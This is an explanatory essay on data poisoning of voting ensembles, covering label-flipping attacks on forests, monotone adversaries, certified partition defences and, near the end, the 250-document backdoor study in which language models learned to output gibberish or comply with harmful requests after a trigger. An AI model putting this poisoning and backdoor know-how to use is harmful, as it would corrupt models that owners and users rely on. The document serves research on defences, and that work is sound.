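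| Labels flipped | Musk2, one forest | Musk2, vote of 21 forests | Android, one forest | Android, vote of 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 87.5% | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| 35% | 69.5% | 81.4% | 76.3% | 96.2% |

The one-half threshold may explain why a single forest's accuracy drops faster and faster as the share of false labels grows. Suppose, as a rough model, that a forest's answer follows the majority label among the five training examples most like the input. If labels are flipped at random, most of those five would have false labels about 1% of the time when 10% of all labels are false, 6% of the time at 20%, and 24% at 35%. The Android forest lost 2, 7 and 23 percentage points of accuracy at those rates. The number five is arbitrary, so the close match shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the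 accelerating loss is what one would expect if false labels matter mainly where they happen to outnumber true ones.

Each of the 21 forests had roughly the same share of false labels as the single forest, but in different examples. A local cluster of false labels could therefore cause errors in one forest but not the rest, and the vote corrected them. On clean data, the vote was less accurate than the single forest, by 3.7 points on Musk2 and 1.7 on the Android apps, because each of its members had less data to learn from. The single forest trained on 21 times as much data as each member, so it can't represent an average member, and the table doesn't show how the vote compares with its members.

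Forests are not always unusually robust to random flips. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that a forest's accuracy declined almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were false. The forest was less robust than both a neural network and a support vector machine, a method that separates classes by the widest possible margin.

Attackers who choose which labels to flip do far more damage. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024), the attacker knows the training data and the training method and flips 10% of the labels. The forests had 2 to 15 trees and did not use resampling, so every tree trained on every false label. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect classifier scores 1. The last column gives scores for a vote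 of 5 to 40 forests, each trained on 2.5% to 20% of the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Clean forest | Poisoned forest | Vote of forests on small subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

A faster version of the attack lowered the score on Musk2 to 0.34. Small subsets always helped, but they restored the original score only on the breast cancer dataset, where a single yes-or-no question already gives an F1 score of 0.95. On Musk2, most of the damage remained. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left them out of the comparison because the flips did so little harm at this budget.

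These experiments on forests show that poison can make a forest worse and that a backdoor can control its answers almost completely. None of them reports the accuracy of the poisoned trees alongside that of their vote, so they do not show how often a poisoned forest is less accurate than its average tree. That part of the argument depends on the arithmetic of voting and on assumptions about q.

### A poisoned ensemble with separate scores

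*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test with a different kind of ensemble. It attacks methods for telling whether a given text was in a language model's training data, and five of these methods are the ensemble's predictors. The paper measures each by the probability that it gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

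Before the attack, the five tests scored between 56% and 65% on a set of texts containing personal data. Poisoning the training data lowered all five scores to below 50%, between 9% and 41%. For this result, a text counted as part of the training data if the two shared a run of seven tokens (words or pieces of words).

Mangaokar and colleagues then examined a method that combines several tests and pools their evidence over many texts. It gives a p-value, which should be low for texts from the training data and high for others. On clean data the values were 0.007 and 0.952. After poisoning, the individual tests were worse than guessing, and combining them gave p-values of 0.999 and below 0.001, which strongly indicated the wrong answer in both cases.

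This looks very much like Condorcet's theorem in reverse, but it doesn't directly measure how much worse the vote does than its members. The individual scores and the p-values are on different scales, the combination is a weighted sum instead of a majority vote, and some of the certainty comes from pooling many texts.

### Would a random member be safer?

If poison makes a vote worse than a randomly drawn member, the owner could switch to a randomized ensemble. Learning theory suggests why this might help. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who knows which input the learner will face and can change a small fraction of the training examples. They allow for the realistic case in which no available rule is perfect. Earlier work had shown that such an attacker can force any deterministic learner's error rate close to 100%,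 even with little poison.

Their simplest example is a learner that sees a series of coin tosses and must predict one more. Suppose the coin is fair, there are 10,000 training tosses, and the attacker may change 100 of them after seeing the toss to be predicted. The number of heads usually lies within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can nearly always make the majority wrong. A learner that takes a vote among the training tosses and predicts the majority outcome is then wrong about 98% of the time. A learner that copies one random training toss, which amounts to asking a single voter, is wrong only 51% of the time, because the attacker has changed just 1% of the tosses.

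Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a suitable randomized learner can keep its error within roughly √(dη) of the best available rule's, where η is the fraction of training examples the attacker may change and d measures how flexible the set of available rules is. The bound can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices. Their learner is not a bagged ensemble, so the theorem does not prove that drawing a random member of one is safe. The bound also grows quickly. With d = 10 and η = 1%, it is already about 32 percentage points, ignoring logarithmic factors.

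If the email provider picked a filter at random, the error rate on the target region would fall from 100% to about 63%. But the error rate on all other mail would rise from 5% to 8%, whether or not anyone had poisoned the data.

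## Can correctly labelled data do the same?

A few correctly labelled examples can make a majority vote wrong on inputs that many of its members get right, at least in a problem designed to show this. These inputs are rare, though, and the vote's error rate still falls towards zero as the clean training set grows.

*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker called a monotone adversary. The training data start with n clean examples, drawn independently from a single source. The attacker knows this source and the correct rule, looks at the clean examples, and adds m examples of its choice, which may include inputs the source would never produce. Every example is correctly labelled. The learner receives all n + m examples in random order and cannot tell which ones the attacker added. The learner is then scored by its error rate on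 new inputs from the clean source, which the attacker cannot influence.

The name comes from other problems in which seemingly helpful changes do harm. For example, adding links within a network's communities and removing links between them can make it harder for an algorithm to find those communities, even though both changes should make the task easier.

People who curate data do something similar with good intentions. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) mentions adding rotated copies of images and duplicating examples of a rare class. These additions depend on the data already in the set, so the final dataset no longer consists of the independent draws that the usual guarantees require.

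### What voting achieves on clean data

In learning theory, the VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a set of rules is. A set of rules shatters a group of inputs if, for every way of assigning two classes to those inputs, some rule in the set produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. Rules of the form "flag every message longer than L words" have VC dimension 1. They can label any single message either way, but they cannot flag the shorter of two messages without flagging the longer one. Rules that flag every message between two lengths have VC dimension 2.

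Suppose that some rule in the set is always correct. A consistent learner returns a rule in the set that fits all of its training examples. On clean data, its expected error rate is at most of order d log(n/d)/n (that is, a fixed constant times this expression), and some consistent learners do no better on some problems. The best guarantee any method can give is of order d/n, and voting among consistent learners achieves it.

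Three voting methods are known to reach this optimum. Hanneke's algorithm (2016) uses about 240 members for 1,000 examples and trains each on at least half of the data. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) recounts that bagging needs far fewer members, a number that grows only as the logarithm of n. Majority-of-Three, the simplest method, splits the data into thirds, trains one member on each, and takes a majority vote. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved that this method is optimal with high probability. Earlier work had proved this only for the average error. The new bound gives the rate at which the error shrinks as the training set grows, but it is too loose to estimate the error in practice. Its constant is ten million, so with d = 3 it is vacuous until the training set has more than 30 million examples.

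Majority-of-Three works because its members train on separate data and so seldom make the same mistake.

Suppose the email provider's mail consists of 250 standard messages, all harmless and equally common. Its set of rules contains one rule that flags nothing and every rule that flags exactly three of the 250 messages, so the VC dimension is 3. The provider draws 1,000 messages at random and trains three filters on separate thirds. Each filter picks at random among the rules that fit its data. Each third leaves out about 66 of the 250 messages, so roughly 46,000 rules fit, and the filter almost always picks one that flags three messages. Its error rate is therefore 3/250, or 1.2%. But two of the three filters rarely flag the same message, so the majority vote's error rate is about 0.04%.

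### How a truthful example misleads a member

The attack starts from inputs that the clean sample missed. Larsen and colleagues use r equally common inputs, where r is a constant times n/log(n/d). They chose r so that a random sample of n misses d or more of these inputs at least half the time. In the mail example, a sample of 1,000 misses 4.5 of the 250 messages on average, and misses at least three 84% of the time.

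The attacker then needs a way to identify the missing inputs using only correctly labelled data. For every group of d inputs, the construction includes one extra input, the group's code. For the provider, a code could be a message that contains only three serial numbers, such as "17, 80, 203", which would give about 2.6 million codes. Codes never occur in natural mail, and every rule in the set classifies them as harmless. When the attacker finds three messages missing from the clean sample, they add m copies of the matching code, correctly labelled "not spam".

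The last part of the construction is a base learner that a code can mislead. If its training data contain a code but none of the three messages that the code lists, it returns the rule that flags those three. Otherwise it returns the rule that flags nothing, which is the correct rule. The learner therefore errs only in the first case, and only on the three missing messages. It is still a consistent learner, because the rule it returns always fits all of its training data.

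If more than half of the members received a copy of the code, the vote is also wrong on every missing input. Its error rate is then d/r, which is of order d log(n/d)/n.

### How many copies the attacker needs

The attacker does not know which examples each member will receive, but they can add enough copies to reach most members. If a member trains on t of the n + m examples, it receives no copy with probability at most

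(n / (n + m))^t ≤ e^(−mt / (n + m)).

With m = 2n/t copies, and m no larger than n, each member has at most a 1/e chance, or about 37%, of missing the code. So on average at most 37% of the members miss it. By Markov's inequality, the chance that half or more of them miss it is at most 74%, so the attacker has at least a 26% chance of reaching a majority. That is enough for the theorem, because a fixed chance of success only changes the constant in the expected error.

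The optimal voting methods all train each member on a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of copies the attack needs does not grow with the training set. The formula gives four copies for Hanneke's algorithm and six for Majority-of-Three. The attack needs more copies when members train on smaller samples. With a million clean examples and members that train on 1,000 each, the formula gives 2,000 copies. But the existing proofs that voting is optimal on clean data assume that each member trains on a fixed fraction of it, so an owner who shrinks the samples for protection loses that guarantee.

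### Is the vote worse than its average member?

Larsen and colleagues compare the vote with the best possible learner, not with its own members. The comparison with the members is an inference from their construction, but a short one. Members with the code have an error rate of d/r, and members without it make no errors. If a share q of the members received the code, then

average member's error rate = q × d/r,

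vote's error rate = d/r if q is above 1/2, and 0 if q is below it.

When q is above one half, the vote therefore errs 1/q times as often as its average member.

This matches the earlier calculation for the target region, but here the ratio applies to all inputs, because no member makes mistakes outside that region and voting can't improve accuracy there. The ensemble resembles the earlier one with 50 perfect members and 51 that share a blind spot, except that here the attacker created the blind spot by adding correctly labelled data.

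The next table shows how the number of copies affects Majority-of-Three in the mail example, given that the clean sample missed at least three messages. The figures are averages over the random split into thirds.

| Copies of the code | Members that receive it | Average member's error rate | Vote's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.40% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 0.67% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.84% | 1.07% |
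| 6 | 91% | 1.09% | 1.20% |

A single copy can reach only one of the three members, and the other two outvote it. Two copies are enough to make the vote less accurate than the average member. The gap is widest with three copies and almost gone with six, because nearly every member then has the code.

With ordinary bagging, one copy is enough, because it appears in the training samples of about 63% of the members. A large bagged ensemble would therefore err about 1.6 times as often as its average member. The earlier calculation for bagging relied on an idealization that holds exactly for this base learner.

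### A learner that picks at random

A reader could object that nobody would use a base learner designed to misread codes. Larsen and colleagues themselves call it "quite unnatural", and they prove a second theorem for a learner that picks at random among all rules that fit its data. This theorem relies on a specially designed set of rules instead of a specially designed learner.

In this version, each rule that flags three ordinary messages also flags every code except its own. A single code, truthfully labelled "not spam", contradicts all of these rules except the one that flags the three missing messages. The correct rule also fits, so a member choosing randomly between the two would be right half the time. To prevent this, the construction includes 1,000 versions of each wrong rule, which differ only on inputs that never occur. A member with the code then picks a wrong rule with probability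 1,000/1,001. The VC dimension rises by at most 2, and the attacker needs no more copies than before.

The vote's error rate is again of order d log(n/d)/n, but it is hardly lower than the average member's. Members without the code also pick almost at random among tens of thousands of wrong rules, so they flag three harmless messages as well, though not the same three. In the mail example, every member's error rate is about 1.2% with or without the attack. The code makes most of them flag the same messages, which raises the vote's error rate from about 0.04% to 1.2%. The attack therefore removes almost all the benefit of voting, but an owner who monitored only the members' individual accuracies would see no change.

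### Limits of the attack

If the owner is willing to change methods, adding more examples cannot raise the error rate much further. Since all labels are correct, the correct rule always fits the data, and any rule that fits the whole training set also fits its clean part. The usual guarantee for a consistent learner, of order d log(n/d)/n, therefore still holds however many examples the attacker adds. The attack removes the voting methods' advantage over a single consistent learner trained on all the data, which is a factor of log(n/d), or about 11.5 with a million clean examples and d = 10.

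This is compatible with the factor-of-two limit on how much worse a vote can be than its average member. The vote can be much worse than the clean optimum because its members are also worse than that optimum.

The attacker also has to see the clean sample first. In the mail example, an attacker who chose a code without seeing the sample would have about a 1 in 175,000 chance of naming three messages that the sample missed. Larsen and colleagues prove more generally that if the attacker must choose the additions without seeing the clean data, some learner keeps an expected error rate of at most d/(n + 1), however many examples the attacker adds.

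The problem is also artificial. A majority vote among all the rules in the set, instead of among trained members, would make no errors, because only about 1.2% of the rules flag any given harmless message. The theorem shows that correct labels alone do not protect a voting ensemble, but it gives no reason to expect that a curator who adds rotated images will cause this kind of failure by accident.

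### A method that fails completely

The one-inclusion graph algorithm is the learner that withstands blind additions. Its error on clean data is also of the optimal order d/n, but it does not use voting, and an attacker who sees the sample can harm it much more.

To classify a new input, the algorithm lists every way the rules could label the training inputs and the new input together. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one input, and chooses one of the two as the link's winner. It chooses the winners to minimize the largest number of links that any labelling loses. If the training labels allow both classes for the new input, the algorithm finds the link between the two labellings that match the training labels and uses the winner's class for the new input.

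Larsen and colleagues found a set of rules with VC dimension 1 on which they can force an error rate of at least 25%, no matter how large the clean sample is. There are 2n equally common inputs, each with a partner that never occurs naturally. The correct rule labels everything 0. Each of the other rules assigns 1 to one input and its partner, and 0 to everything else.

On clean data, the all-0 labelling has one link for each different input in the sample and one for the new input. The algorithm lets it lose at most one of these links, which is unlikely to be the new input's. The attacker adds the partner of every input in the sample. The rules for those inputs now differ from the correct rule in two places, so their links disappear and only the new input's link remains. The algorithm's criterion is met whichever labelling wins that link, so if the algorithm chooses at random, it is wrong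 half the time. At least half of new inputs are missing from the sample, so the overall error rate is at least 25%.

A consistent learner's error rate would still shrink on the same data as n grew. But even on clean data, the one-inclusion graph algorithm is the only method known to guarantee vanishing error for general classification with many classes. Larsen and colleagues left open whether any method can guarantee this in that setting against a monotone adversary.

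### Can any learner avoid the penalty?

Their main open question was whether some learner for two classes could keep the clean rate, of order d/n, when the attacker sees the sample. Johny reports that Mehrotra answered it in August 2026. If the VC dimension is 1, some learner can keep the clean rate. For every higher VC dimension, there are sets of rules on which no learner can guarantee a rate of better order than consistent learners achieve. This holds even for learners that make random choices or return rules from outside the set.

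Mehrotra's attacker can add examples to the clean sample so that two different rules could have produced the same final dataset. The rules disagree on an input that is common enough to matter, and no analysis of the data can show which rule is correct.

The number of additions this attack needs grows rapidly with n. If the attacker adds only m examples, some learner still achieves an error rate of order d(m + 1)/n. With six additions, this is within a constant factor of the clean rate. The logarithmic penalty that a few copies of a code impose on Majority-of-Three is therefore a weakness of voting, although the penalty from unlimited additions is not.

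A learner that may decline to answer can limit the harm from such data. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, with an attacker who may insert any number of their own. The labels are again truthful. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. If the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed, it can make only order d log T mistakes over T rounds and abstain on at most two clean inputs on average. If it does not know this and the attacker fixes the insertions in advance, the best balance is order √(dT) mistakes and order √(dT) abstentions on clean inputs.

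Johny shows that some learners do not need this protection. A learner is insertion-stable if adding correct examples never makes it err on an input it would otherwise get right. Its error rate is then never higher than it would have been on the clean examples alone, however many correct examples the attacker adds.

One such learner is the Closure algorithm, which flags an input only if every rule that fits the data flags it. Suppose each of the provider's rules flags all messages whose length and number of links both fall within certain ranges. On a graph of length against links, each rule is a rectangle, and Closure returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the known spam. Correctly labelled additions can extend this rectangle towards the true one but never beyond it. The rectangles have VC dimension 4, and Johny's bound on the expected error rate is 118/n, with no logarithm.

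Closure does not work well for every set of rules, and where it works can't be predicted from VC dimension alone. Johny compares two sets that both have VC dimension 2. In the first, each rule flags at most two inputs, and Closure keeps an error rate of order 1/n under attack. The second is one of Mehrotra's sets, for which an attack can force every learner's error rate up to order log(n)/n.

Closure would never make a mistake in Larsen and colleagues' voting constructions. The rule that flags nothing always fits the data, so Closure flags nothing, no matter what code the attacker adds.

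## How much poisoning can a voting ensemble withstand?

A majority vote withstands poisoning as long as most members stay clean. The strongest defences therefore give each training example to only one member, which lets an ensemble of 50 provably withstand up to 25 poisoned examples. Splitting the data this way makes the members less accurate, because each has less to learn from, and it does not help if the poison gets into something all the members share.

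### One example, one member

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes the simplest such defence. The owner splits the training set into separate partitions, trains one member on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can then change at most one vote.

Suppose the email provider trains 50 filters this way, and on some message 35 of them vote "not spam" and 15 vote "spam". Each filter that an attacker turns narrows the lead by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Ten turned filters produce a tie at 25 votes each, so the result depends on the tie rule, which the provider must fix in advance. If ties go to "not spam", the prediction survives any ten poisoned examples and the attacker needs 11. If ties go to "spam", ten are enough and the certificate is only nine. In general,

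certificate = (votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. With more than two classes, the certificate is the smallest value that any rival class gives.

The proof requires that an example's partition depend only on the example itself. If the provider assigned messages to filters in turn as they arrived, one inserted message would move every later message to a different filter and so change all 50. Levine and Feizi instead compute a number from each example's content (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and use it to choose the partition. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort each partition and fix the random seeds.

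Altering an example counts as deleting one and inserting another, so it may affect two partitions. A certificate of ten therefore covers ten inserted or deleted messages, but only five altered ones.

The provider does not need clean data to compute a certificate. The theorem covers any two training sets that differ by no more than the certified number of examples, whichever one is poisoned. If the filters' training data contains ten poisoned messages, the provider can still conclude from a vote of 35 to 15 that filters trained without those messages would have given the same answer.

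*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these certificates also cover backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool an ensemble trained without poison. The certificate for a message containing the trigger guarantees that the poison did not change the ensemble's answer to that message.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate protects wrong predictions as well as right ones. If 35 of the 50 filters wrongly let a spam message through, ten poisoned examples cannot correct the mistake. The vote is wrong on that message, while a randomly picked filter would be right 30% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified against an attack of a given size.

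The vote makes no error on inputs where its prediction is correct and certified, so it cannot do worse than its average member there, but it can do worse on other inputs. Suppose an ensemble of 50 has a certified accuracy of 60% against ten poisoned examples. An attack of that size might leave every member right on the certified 60% of inputs and make the vote wrong by 26 to 24 on all the others. The vote would then be 60% accurate and its average member about 79%.

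In the 35-to-15 case, 11 poisoned examples are just past the certified limit. The vote then fails, although a filter picked at random would still be right 48% of the time.

### Certificates for bagging

Random resamples can also support certificates if they are small enough. Jia, Cao and Gong, in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who alters r of N training examples when each member trains on K random draws. A resample contains none of the altered examples with probability (1 − r/N)^K. In the worst case, every member whose resample does contain one switches from the leading class to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead, as a share of all votes, is greater than

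2 × (1 − (1 − r/N)^K).

If each resample is as large as the training set, certifying a prediction against a single altered example would require a lead of 126%. A lead cannot exceed 100%, so the method cannot certify ordinary bagging.

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 members on the MNIST digits, each on a resample of 100 draws from 60,000 images. If an attacker alters 100 images, only about 15% of resamples contain one, so a lead of 31 percentage points is enough to withstand the attack. The ensemble's certified accuracy was 91.1%, the share of test digits it classified correctly with a sufficient lead. Larger resamples made the ensemble more accurate on clean data, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the number of altered images grew.

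The certificate describes the vote of an unlimited number of members, and the vote of the 1,000 trained members is only an estimate of it. Jia and colleagues added a safety margin for the error in this estimate, so they can be 99.9% confident that the certificates for the 10,000 test digits are all correct. They also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the members learn.

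### Getting more from the same votes

Partitions have done better than random resamples on the CIFAR-10 photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that partitions certified more than 46% of test images against ten inserted examples, while resamples certified less than 40%. The comparison is not exact, because the certificates for resamples also cover ten altered examples.

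Their own method, Finite Aggregation, lets each example reach several members but trains proportionally more members. The provider could split its mail into 500 parts and send each part to ten of 500 filters. Each filter would still train on a fiftieth of the data, and a poisoned message would still reach only 2% of the filters.

The gain comes from knowing which filters share each part. With 50 separate partitions, an attacker can aim every poisoned message at a filter that votes for the leading class. With 500 overlapping filters, the ten that receive a given message will usually include some that already vote for the runner-up, and changing those doesn't help the attacker. Suppose the vote is 350 to 150 and every group of ten splits seven to three. Each poisoned message then changes at most seven votes, so the prediction survives 14 poisoned messages instead of ten. Real groups split less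 evenly and the attacker can pick the most favourable ones, so the measured gains were smaller. Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by at most 3 to 5 percentage points on three image datasets, and it required training many times as many models.

When there are more than two classes, some members may vote for neither of the two leading classes, and a plain vote ignores which of the two they scored higher. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every member votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

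Suppose 20 of 50 filters vote "personal", 17 vote "newsletter" and 13 vote "spam", and ties go to "personal". If an attacker switches two filters from "personal" to "newsletter", "newsletter" wins a plain vote by 19 to 18. But if ten of the 13 "spam" voters prefer "personal" to "newsletter", "personal" wins the second round by 30 to 20 before any filters are switched.

The attacker can still change the first round by turning four "personal" votes into "spam". That leaves "personal" with 16 votes and the other two classes with 17 each, so "personal" is eliminated before the second round. The prediction therefore survives three poisoned examples instead of one, as long as "personal" would also beat "spam" comfortably in the second round. The second round makes no difference when there are only two classes.

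The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to about 5 points over Finite Aggregation alone. Combined with a version of partitioning that uses more computing power to improve each member, it raised certified accuracy by up to 27 points over the previous best. In some cases, plain partitions with a run-off also beat Finite Aggregation with about one thirty-second of the training computation.

All these certificates treat each input separately, as if the attacker could poison the data afresh for each one. A real attacker has to use one poisoned training set for all inputs. Suppose three filters vote on three messages, and each filter is wrong about a different one. Every vote is right by two to one, so corrupting one filter could reverse any of them, and the certified accuracy against one poisoned example is zero. But corrupting a filter cannot reverse the vote on the message it already gets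 wrong, so at least one of the three votes stays right whichever filter the attacker chooses.

Collective certificates, such as those of Chen and colleagues, use this to guarantee a minimum accuracy over a whole test set. They do not show which predictions are safe, so they are more useful for choosing a defence than for deciding whether to trust its prediction for a particular message.

### What the protection costs

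Each additional partition leaves less data for each member. Levine and Feizi's results show how quickly this loss can outweigh the benefit of adding partitions. The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted examples at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Members | Average member accuracy | Vote's accuracy | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
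| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

On the digits, 3,000 members learn from about 20 images each, and the vote still works well. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, even 50 members are too many for good accuracy, whereas an ordinary network trained on all the images gets well over 90% right. Adding members raises the largest possible certificate, which is half their number, but it also makes each member weaker, and weaker members agree less. On the traffic signs, doubling the number of members cut the tolerated attack from 20 examples to four.

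On this clean data, the vote is more accurate than its average member in every row, by up to 44 points. The members in the second row are wrong slightly more than half the time, but their wrong votes are spread over nine classes.

Perhaps no defence can avoid this drawback. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider a task on which even the most data-efficient training method needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably. They conjecture that, with N training examples, every defence does no better than random guessing on that input once the attacker can poison some constant multiple of N/n examples. The attacker may add and remove examples and knows where the clean data come from.

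A simple case shows why the two quantities are linked. Suppose the provider can already tell apart 100 equally common kinds of mail and only has to learn which of 100 folders each kind belongs in. It needs on the order of 100 labelled messages before it is likely to have seen any particular kind. An attacker who swaps the labels of two kinds changes about 2% of the data. The result looks exactly like clean data from a provider that uses those two folders the other way round, so no analysis of the data can tell the two situations apart. With 1,000 kinds, learning would take ten times as many examples, and the attacker would need to change only about 0.2% of the data.

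Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this problem and for two others. In one, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner can only memorize them. In the other, each class forms a round cloud of points around its own centre. They left the general case open.

If the conjecture is true, partitioning is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor. If an owner has 50,000 examples and each member needs 1,000, the owner can train 50 members and withstand up to 25 poisoned examples, which is half of N/n. To withstand more, the owner needs members that can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues achieved this by applying standard automatic distortions to the training images. On CIFAR-10, members then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the owner could train twice as many. The number of poisoned examples the ensemble could withstand roughly doubled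 on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

### Certified defences in 2026

Partition voting was still the leading certified defence against general poisoning in 2026, according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. But the paper also questions the use of many partitions. Its method, EnsembleCert, drops the assumption that a single false label can change a member's vote. It calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each member's vote to each class, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's result. If an attacker must change the votes of 11 filters and each takes five false labels, the number of false labels the ensemble is certified to withstand rises from ten to 54.

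With this more precise count, a few large partitions can be better than many small ones. On CIFAR-10, half of the correct predictions withstood 219 false labels with ten members, but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the data often had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. In distinguishing the digit 1 from 7, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's was zero.

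These results cover only false labels, not inserted or altered images. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate. Using few partitions was better only when a strong penalty kept members from fitting individual labels too closely. With a weak penalty, adding partitions helped at first. Partitioning is therefore most useful when the members are fragile, and an owner who can prove that a single model is robust may not need an ensemble.

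### Poison that reaches many members

A certificate gives the number of poisoned examples an ensemble can withstand, regardless of how many attackers submit them. Fifty filters can withstand at most 25 false reports, and a spammer with 2,000 accounts can easily submit more. The provider could assign messages to filters by the account that reported them. Each account would then affect only one filter, and the certificate would give the number of malicious accounts the ensemble can withstand. This would protect against one very active account, but not against a spammer with 2,000 accounts.

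Copied sources cause a similar problem for models trained on web pages. Exact copies of a page end up in the same partition because their content is identical, but copies with slightly different wording or layout can end up in many partitions. An attacker who edits one encyclopedia article may therefore reach most of the members through the sites that republish it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical training set for language models. Grouping near-copies before partitioning would help, but only with the copies it detects.

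*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning to linked data, such as accounts in a social network. The examples need not be independent, as long as changing one does not move another to a different partition. Each link and each label then affects only one member. If the assignment rule let one change affect several members, the certificate would shrink. For a 35-to-15 vote, it would fall from ten to five if each poisoned example could change the votes of two of the 50 filters.

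A shared pretrained model is a more serious weakness, because poisoning it can affect every member at once. Levine and Feizi tested a version of their method in which one network learned image features from the whole training set without labels, and each member used those features but trained on only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, the shared features raised the vote's accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images were certified to withstand 392 false labels. But the certificate assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. Jia and colleagues also improved their results on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network, which they assumed was clean.

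If someone had poisoned the shared network, partitioning the labels would not protect any member. All of them might then make the same mistake, and the vote would be no more accurate than its average member. Its large lead would produce a large certificate, but that certificate would be worthless. Owners who build an ensemble from one downloaded model face this risk unless they have good reason to trust its source.

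### The 250-document attack

Souly and colleagues found that the extra clean data used to train larger models does not protect them from poisoning. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter and the rest on half or double that amount. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed.

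For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant, gave a similar result. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training.

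If the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the training data does not, partitioning should help, because it divides those documents among the members. Suppose the owner of the 13-billion-parameter model splits its 260 billion tokens into 50 partitions of 5.2 billion. Each partition is close in size to the smallest training sets in the study, so we can reasonably assume that it would still take about 250 poisoned documents to compromise each member. Suppose also that every member is right without poison and that the vote is between two answers.

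An attacker who knows the assignment rule can adjust each document until it falls in a chosen partition. Poisoning 26 of the 50 members would take 26 × 250 = 6,500 documents. If the rule is secret, the documents spread at random, and about half of the members receive 250 or more when the total is around 50 × 250 = 12,500. The number needed to poison one member is between 100 and 250, so the lower ends of these estimates are 2,600 and 5,000. Partitioning would therefore multiply the number of documents an attacker needs by roughly 26 to 50.

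That is a real improvement, but 12,500 documents would still be less than 0.01% of the training text, far below what an attacker might reach through Wikipedia. The members would also be very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5.2 billion tokens suit a model with about 260 million parameters, so the owner would have 50 models of that size instead of one with 13 billion parameters. The formal certificate would cover at most 25 documents, far fewer than the estimate, because it assumes that one document can compromise a member.

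As with bagging, when the threshold is sharp, the vote would be much worse than its average member only within a narrow range of poisoned-document counts. With a secret rule and a threshold of 250, this range runs from about 12,500 documents, which would corrupt half of the members, to 14,500, which would corrupt about 99%.

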